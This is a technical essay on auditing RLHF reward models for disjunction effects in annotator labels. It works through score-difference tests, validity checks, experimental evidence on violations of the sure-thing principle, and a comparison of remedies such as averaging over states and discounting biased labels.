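The audit gives the reward model the same two responses under the same three conditions, with the annotator's note in the prompt. Let d_H be the score of A minus the score of B when hypertension is present, d_N the same difference when it is absent, and d_U the difference when it is unknown. The audit compares d_U with d_H and d_N, and with the labels.

Both comparisons are necessary. If 85% and 75% of annotators choose A in the two known states and 45% choose it in the unknown state, the corresponding reward differences are 1.73, 1.10 and −0.20. A reward model with the first two differences and a d_U of 1.4 is consistent with expected utility, but it predicts that 80% of annotators will choose A in the unknown state when only 45% do. A model with a d_U of −0.20 predicts the labels correctly but prefers B in the unknown state despite preferring A in both known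 states. If a system averages the known-state scores instead of scoring the unknown state directly, the audit should use the average difference as d_U. Here it would be about 1.4 at even odds, so the system would also overpredict how often annotators choose A.

Each prompt has its own arbitrary zero point, as *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) also points out, so a fall in A's score when the note is removed is meaningless if B's score falls by the same amount.

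The sign of d_U is better evidence than its size. Suppose every annotator truly prefers A in all three conditions but gives the wrong answer 10% of the time in the two known states and 30% of the time in the unknown one. A then receives 90%, 90% and 70% of the labels, and an accurate reward model has reward differences of 2.2, 2.2 and 0.85. The third difference is outside the range of the other two even though no annotator's preference has reversed. Errors of this kind move d_U towards zero but can't change its sign while their rate stays below one half.

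*Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun and Shen, 2024) proposes training reward models with an ordinary binary classifier, which can rank every response correctly and still distort the sizes of the score differences. For such models, only the sign of a score difference is meaningful, so the clearest warning in an audit is a d_U with the opposite sign to both d_H and d_N.

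Before attributing a reversal to the missing fact, auditors should check how much the model's preferences vary with wording alone. Zhou and Li wrote three versions of each prompt that expressed the same preference. The most accurate scalar reward model ranked four responses in the same order under all three versions 58% of the time. An AI judge of similar accuracy, which wrote out a full ranking, did so 16% of the time. The sign of one difference should be more stable than the order of four responses, but an audit still needs several wordings of each condition and should report how often the reversal appears across them.

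Shared words could also produce a false reversal. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* found that AI judges and reward models that could see the stored facts chose the personalised response considerably more often than users did. A reward model might similarly favour a response about blood pressure whenever the prompt contains the word "hypertension". The word appears in both "has hypertension" and "does not have hypertension" but not in a prompt without a note, so the model's preference could reverse in the unknown state even if the labels contain no disjunction effect. The explicit note that the user may or may not have hypertension also contains the word, so a reversal caused by shared words should disappear when auditors use that note.

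A model can also pass by ignoring the state. To detect this, auditors need control pairs in which the better response clearly depends on the state, such as a pair where one response recommends strong coffee before exercise and the other recommends switching to decaf. They can measure the result with the flip rate used by Wang and colleagues, which is the share of correct choices that change when the context changes to favour the other response. Wang and colleagues used an altered context only if every user it could describe would prefer the other response. With real annotators, auditors would first have to confirm that most people switch. They should also test the control pairs inside conversations of realistic length, since Ghate and colleagues found that models used a relevant fact much less reliably when it came with many others.

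### Why the usual checks can pass

Held-out accuracy can miss the problem when few test prompts leave the state unknown. Zhou and Li point out that most public benchmarks assume one universal preference for each prompt, so they have no matched prompts on which a preference could reverse.

Transitivity checks test for cycles, such as preferring A to B, B to C and C to A. A scalar reward model always passes within a prompt because it gives each response a single score, and ranking by score can't produce a cycle. AI judges that compare responses directly can produce cycles, but a judge that produces none could still have a disjunction effect, which involves only two responses and appears only when the prompt changes.

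The overall fit of a Bradley-Terry model depends on how well it predicts the labels for each prompt separately. A reward model that reproduces shares of 85% and 75% for the two known states and 45% for the unknown state fits as well as any model can, even though it reproduces the reversal. A model that misses the reversal may also seem to fit well. Most pairs have only one label, so developers can't compare predicted and observed shares for each pair. They can only group pairs with similar predictions and compare averages. Suppose a model predicts 80% for each of eight pairs in a group. If the true share is 45% for one pair with an unknown state and 85% for the other seven, the average is 80% and the model appears perfectly calibrated.

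### Combining the results

The table below applies when most annotators prefer A in both known states and the test meets the three validity conditions. "True reversals" are those that remain after using repeated judgements to correct for errors. The table doesn't apply if annotators change their answers about half the time on exact repeats, because they then have no stable preference for a reward model to represent.

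| What the labels show | d_U has the same sign as d_H and d_N | d_U has the opposite sign to both | All three differences are similar, and control pairs rarely flip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most prefer A when the state is unknown; no true reversals | No mismatch found for this pair | The model created the reversal; check wording and shared words | Right for this pair, but the model ignores the state and will fail on others |
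| Most prefer A when the state is unknown; a minority truly reverses | The model matches the majority but hides the minority's disjunction effect | The model wrongly gives the minority's choice in the unknown state | The model matches the majority only because it ignores the state |
| Most prefer B when the state is unknown; no true reversals | The model mispredicts a dip produced by consistent annotators | The model predicts the dip correctly, but averaging its known-state scores would not | The model gives one answer in every condition, so it is wrong in at least one |
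| Most prefer B when the state is unknown; many truly reverse | The model has failed to learn a disjunction effect, or its design rules one out | The model has learned the annotators' disjunction effect | The model has blended conflicting labels into one score |

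## Which judgement the reward model should represent

An audit can show that a reward model has learned its annotators' disjunction effect, but the developer still has to decide whether to keep it. In the cholesterol example, a model that recommends waiting to join the gym agrees with the annotator's unknown-state judgement and conflicts with the two known-state judgements. Which judgement should count depends partly on what annotators would say once they noticed the conflict, and partly on why the developer asked for their judgements.

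### The case for calling it a mistake

An assistant that recommends waiting today will recommend joining once the result arrives, whatever the result is. By waiting, the user misses some exercise and learns nothing that affects the decision. If the gym has a discount that ends today, waiting also costs money. This is predictable, so the advice to wait looks like an error unless knowing the result would itself make joining more worthwhile.

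According to *The Disjunction Effect in Choice under Uncertainty*, people obey the sure-thing principle once they are aware of their preferences under each outcome. A developer who trains on the unknown-state choice may therefore be preserving a judgement that annotators would take back if someone pointed out the inconsistency. Esponda and Vespa think that, in the problems they studied, people fail to imagine an event more because they can't than because they prefer not to. They acknowledge that the question isn't settled, since imagining takes effort and people may reasonably save it. Annotators with hundreds of pairs to judge have good reason to save effort, but that doesn't justify giving the user worse advice.

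Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022), in *When Choices Are Mistakes*, asked people which rules they wanted their choices to follow, had them choose between lotteries, and then showed them where their choices broke those rules. Many people revised their choices to fit the rules. Eighty-three percent wanted to follow the sure-thing principle, and 75% of them then violated it. When shown the conflict, these violators were about twice as likely to change their choices (34%) as to give up the principle (16%), but about half did neither.

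### The case for calling it a considered judgement

Herweg, Hippel and colleagues (2026), in *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk*, modified this experiment to meet two objections. They dropped the nonsensical rules that the original had mixed with the standard ones, because these may have made the standard rules look better than they are. The original had also let people revise only if they had endorsed a rule and then broken it, so the new version let everyone revisit everything. They counted a violation as a mistake if the person corrected the choices and ended up endorsing the rule, and as intentional if the person kept the choices and ended up rejecting it.

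About 70% of the violations that fitted one of these descriptions were intentional. Roughly half of the participants could be classified individually, and 52% of those intentionally violated at least one of the four rules tested. One of these rules, branch independence, is close to Savage's P2. The researchers picked lotteries where a person might break a rule to avoid later regret, which probably raised the share of intentional violations.

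In 1974 Slovic and Tversky tested the principle by giving 29 people an Allais-type problem with imaginary money, showing them an argument against the choices they had made, and letting them choose again. Violations remained common. According to Herweg and colleagues, a recent replication confirmed this under modern standards. It paid its 147 participants for one of their choices, picked at random. Those who had violated the principle read Savage's argument for it, and those who had obeyed it read Allais's argument for a particular violation.

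| First choices | Argument they read | Obeyed afterwards | Violated afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obeyed (87 people) | Against the principle | 54 | 33 |
| Violated (60 people) | For the principle | 32 | 28 |

The number of violators barely changed, from 60 to 61, because changes in opposite directions nearly cancelled out. Of the 60 original violators, 32 stopped violating the principle after reading the argument for it, while 33 other people started after reading the opposite argument. Some people in both groups would probably have changed their choices without reading anything, but there was no comparison group to estimate how many.

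The direction of the violations is more informative than their total. Before the arguments, people violated the principle about equally often in two directions. Allais had defended one of them as reasonable, and nobody seems to have a defence of the other. Afterwards, 50 people violated it in the direction Allais defended and 11 in the other. People seem to keep only the violations they can see a reason for.

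Like the earlier Allais-type violations, these are not disjunction effects, so the experiments can't establish that annotators would stand by a disjunction effect. They do suggest that it would depend on whether the annotator had a reason for the choice. If Tversky and Shafir are right that people who don't know the outcome lack a clear reason to act, most should give up the unknown-state choice when they see all three choices together. An annotator who chose the livelier answer about coffee because nothing else came to mind would probably do the same. But one who rejected "bring your cholesterol down" because it would confuse someone still waiting for a result would probably keep the choice.

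Developers could find out by showing annotators their three labels side by side and letting them change any of the three. They should do this for consistent sets of labels too, as Herweg and colleagues did with lottery choices, so that annotators don't take the invitation to revise as a hint that something is wrong.

Some philosophers reject the sure-thing principle for a different reason. Gallow argues in *The Sure Thing Principle Leads to Instability* that no plausible theory can both satisfy the principle and give stable advice, which doesn't change as a person makes up their mind. The argument applies when leaning towards an option gives a person evidence about the state. Leaning towards a response gives an annotator no evidence about the user's cholesterol, so the argument is little reason to accept a disjunction effect in labels.

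### Why developers ask annotators

Even if an annotator stands by the unknown-state choice, the developer may not be obliged to follow it. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) distinguishes three roles for annotators: they can extend the designers' judgement to cases the designers have no time for, provide evidence, or exercise authority as representatives of the public.

Under extension, designers have no reason to keep a label they disagree with. If they accept the sure-thing principle, they can overrule the unknown-state choice. Coyne gives InstructGPT as an example, because OpenAI's researchers wrote that they were aligning the model to their own preferences and screened annotators partly for agreement with them. But if designers judged their reference examples without knowing the state, those examples may contain the same effect, and screening for agreement would then select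 annotators who share it. Designers who want to overrule annotators on this ground should first judge some pairs in all three conditions themselves.

Evidence can be about facts or about what a community prefers, and the two have opposite implications here. Suppose annotators are judging which coffee advice is medically better. If response A is better both for people with hypertension and for people without it, then it is better for someone who hasn't said whether they have it. An unknown-state label for B is therefore weak evidence against two more informative labels, and the developer should usually discount it. The developer should still check the conflict, because the annotator may have thought of a case that the two notes left out, such as pregnancy.

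If the labels are instead evidence of what people prefer, the unknown-state share is what the developer is trying to measure. A developer who replaced 36% with 64% because 64% is more consistent would be misreporting the survey. Coyne argues that for this purpose developers should keep the percentage rather than reduce it to a majority verdict.

If the annotators have authority, their decision counts because of who they are, whether or not it is correct. This requires a random or representative group, which few annotation workforces are, and designers who have agreed to follow its decisions. A developer then can't delete a choice for being inconsistent, but could reasonably ask the group to reconsider it. Reconsidering may not help, because majority rule can produce a reversal even when no member has an inconsistency to correct, as in the earlier example of a group with no violators.

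Coyne recommends splitting annotation into separate qualities and choosing a role for each. Labels about medication doses should serve as evidence about facts, labels about offensiveness as evidence about community standards, labels about political controversies as authority, and labels about tone mainly as extension. The coffee example mixes at least two of these. An annotator who reads the note about hypertension may judge which answer is medically better, but without the note may judge which is nicer to read. Because these are different questions, separate labels for medical quality and readability might remove the reversal without overruling any annotator.

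A developer also shouldn't claim one role while using another. Coyne warns that a company can appear to pass responsibility to experts or the public while keeping control of the judgements. A developer would do this if it removed the labels that break an axiom and described the rest as the public's preferences.

### Comparing the remedies

Developers have at least five ways to handle the conflict. The table applies each to the gambling example, in which 69% chose to play after a win, 59% after a loss and 36% when the result was unknown. The last column gives the share choosing to play that a perfectly fitted reward model would predict when the prompt doesn't state the result, except in the first row, where the remedy supplies the result.

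| Remedy | How it treats the unknown-state choice | Predicted share for playing |
|---|---|---|
| Put the missing fact in the prompt | As a gap to fill | 69% or 59% |
| Label each state and average the scores | As a mistake | 64% at even odds |
| Keep unknown-state labels as their own case | As a judgement to respect | 36% |
| Train annotators to weigh the states | As a mistake they can learn to avoid | 59% to 69%, if training works fully |
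| Give less weight to labels judged biased | As a mistake to discount | Anything from 36% to nearly 100% |

Adding the missing fact to the prompt doesn't require deciding which judgement the reward model should represent. It removes the mismatch that arises when annotators know something the model doesn't, if the model learns to use the added context. This works well for hypertension, because the user usually knows whether they have it. It doesn't work for a pending test result, because writing "result unknown" in the prompt only helps the model learn the annotators' preference reversal.

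Any missing fact added to a prompt also has to be true. If annotators guess it, the reward model learns from judgements made for a user who may not exist. And if developers complete every prompt before training, the model will have no labels for incomplete prompts, which real users will keep sending.

**Averaging over states.** Annotators judge the responses once for each possible state, and the developer combines the scores. The resulting policy can't show a disjunction effect, so this is the natural choice for questions of fact. The developer can also weight the states by real figures for how common each one is among people who ask the question, which are likely to be better than an annotator's guess. A wrong figure can reverse the advice only when the states favour different responses.

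Averaging ignores any reason that exists only because the user doesn't know the state, such as the need for advice that makes sense before a test result arrives. It can also override consistent annotators, as in the earlier example where the average favoured playing although 80% of annotators would have refused. Collecting some unknown-state labels as a check, without training on them, would at least expose such cases.

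**Keeping the unknown state separate** fixes the failure to predict unknown-state labels, and it suits developers who want to measure preferences or defer to a representative group. It preserves every judgement, including careless ones. It also requires many more labels. Five yes-or-no facts have 32 combinations when all are known, but 243 when each can also be unknown. Labelling them all would be impractical, so the model would have to generalise from a few.

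In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues tried to train people to make choices that fit the formula the learning algorithm assumes. Participants learned what each object and type of terrain on a grid was worth, then compared short paths taken by a vehicle. The partial return formula rates a path by the rewards collected along it, while the regret formula rates it by how far its moves fall short of the best possible ones. In the researchers' example, partial return rates winning a lottery above losing it, while regret rates buying the ticket as a poor decision. This resembles the difference between judging a known outcome and judging a choice made before the outcome.

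Showing people the calculated partial return or regret of each path made their choices fit that formula better (p < 0.01 for both), with about 40 people per group. This requires the true rewards, which developers don't have. Teaching people to do the calculation also worked for both formulas, with ten people per group. When other participants learned a formula on one task and then judged paths in a different one, only the partial-return training carried over. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suspect that learning regret and then a new task tired people out. Untrained participants' choices also fitted regret fairly well, which left less room to improve.

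Changing only the question had smaller effects. Asking which path had "better immediate outcomes" significantly shifted choices towards partial return, but asking which reflected "better decision-making" did not significantly shift them towards regret. In a version of the task with chance events, a question meant to encourage a third formula significantly shifted choices towards regret instead.

Labels that fitted the formula more closely also didn't guarantee a better reward function. People trained in partial return gave such labels, but the rewards learned from them led to good behaviour less often than rewards learned from untrained people's labels. The researchers attribute this to the difficulty of identifying the true rewards from partial-return labels.

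For preference labels, the equivalent would be to teach annotators to judge each state first and then weigh the results. If that worked, a reward model built to average over states would fit the labels. But tests would then show no disjunction effects, whether annotators had come to agree with the principle or were only following instructions, so developers should collect some labels before the training. Such training suits annotators whose role is to extend the designers' judgement, but it undermines any claim that annotators have authority of their own. Coyne counts coaching through worked examples among the practices that take away annotators' independence.

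**Discounting biased labels.** Horter and colleagues apply their weight, b, inside the Bradley-Terry formula, fitting σ(b · d) instead of σ(d). If D is the estimated probability that the chosen answer reflects a bias, the weight is

b = σ(k · (θ − D)).

In the larger experiment, k was 30 and θ was 0.4, so the weight is about 0.998 when D is 0.2, 0.5 when D is 0.4, and 0.002 when D is 0.6. The method improved results with three biased labels to every unbiased one, and with five to one it reached 53.5% unbiased answers, compared with 1.8% for ordinary training. It also improved a second base model, from 45.8% to 60.0%, and didn't significantly change scores on an unrelated test of truthfulness.

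The weight has to depend on the choice as well as the prompt. On a small dataset, weights based only on how likely the prompt was to trigger a bias gave 9.4% unbiased answers, no better than the 9.9% from ordinary training. The gambling example shows why, since giving every label in the unknown state a weight of 0.5 doubles the size of the reversal. Matching the observed 36% then requires 0.5 · d = −0.58, so d becomes −1.15.

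Reducing the weight of only the stopping labels makes the best-fitting score higher for playing once that weight falls below 0.36/0.64, or about 0.56. A weight of about 0.37 reproduces the average of the known states. At 0.0025, the weight for D = 0.6, the score difference is about 6.1, which implies that 99.8% of annotators prefer playing, although only 36% chose it. Discounting can therefore remove a reversal, but it gives the right score difference only by chance, and a heavy discount leaves the majority's labels with almost no effect.

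Horter and colleagues recognise the risk of paternalism, but respond that they reinterpret choices only where long-running experiments have found people to be less rational. This defence is reasonable for questions with a correct answer, like those in their datasets, but weaker for disjunction effects, because the gamble result has replicated poorly and people who violate related axioms often stand by their choices.

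*Patterning in Practice* (2026) proposes another way to reweight labels. The method measures how a property of the trained reward model changes when individual training pairs get more or less weight, then retrains the model on the same data with new weights. A developer could use it to encourage the score difference in the unknown state to fall between the differences in the two known states. Unlike a detector that examines one label at a time, this would take all three conditions into account. But it would discount labels for their effect on the model, even when annotators had good reasons for them.
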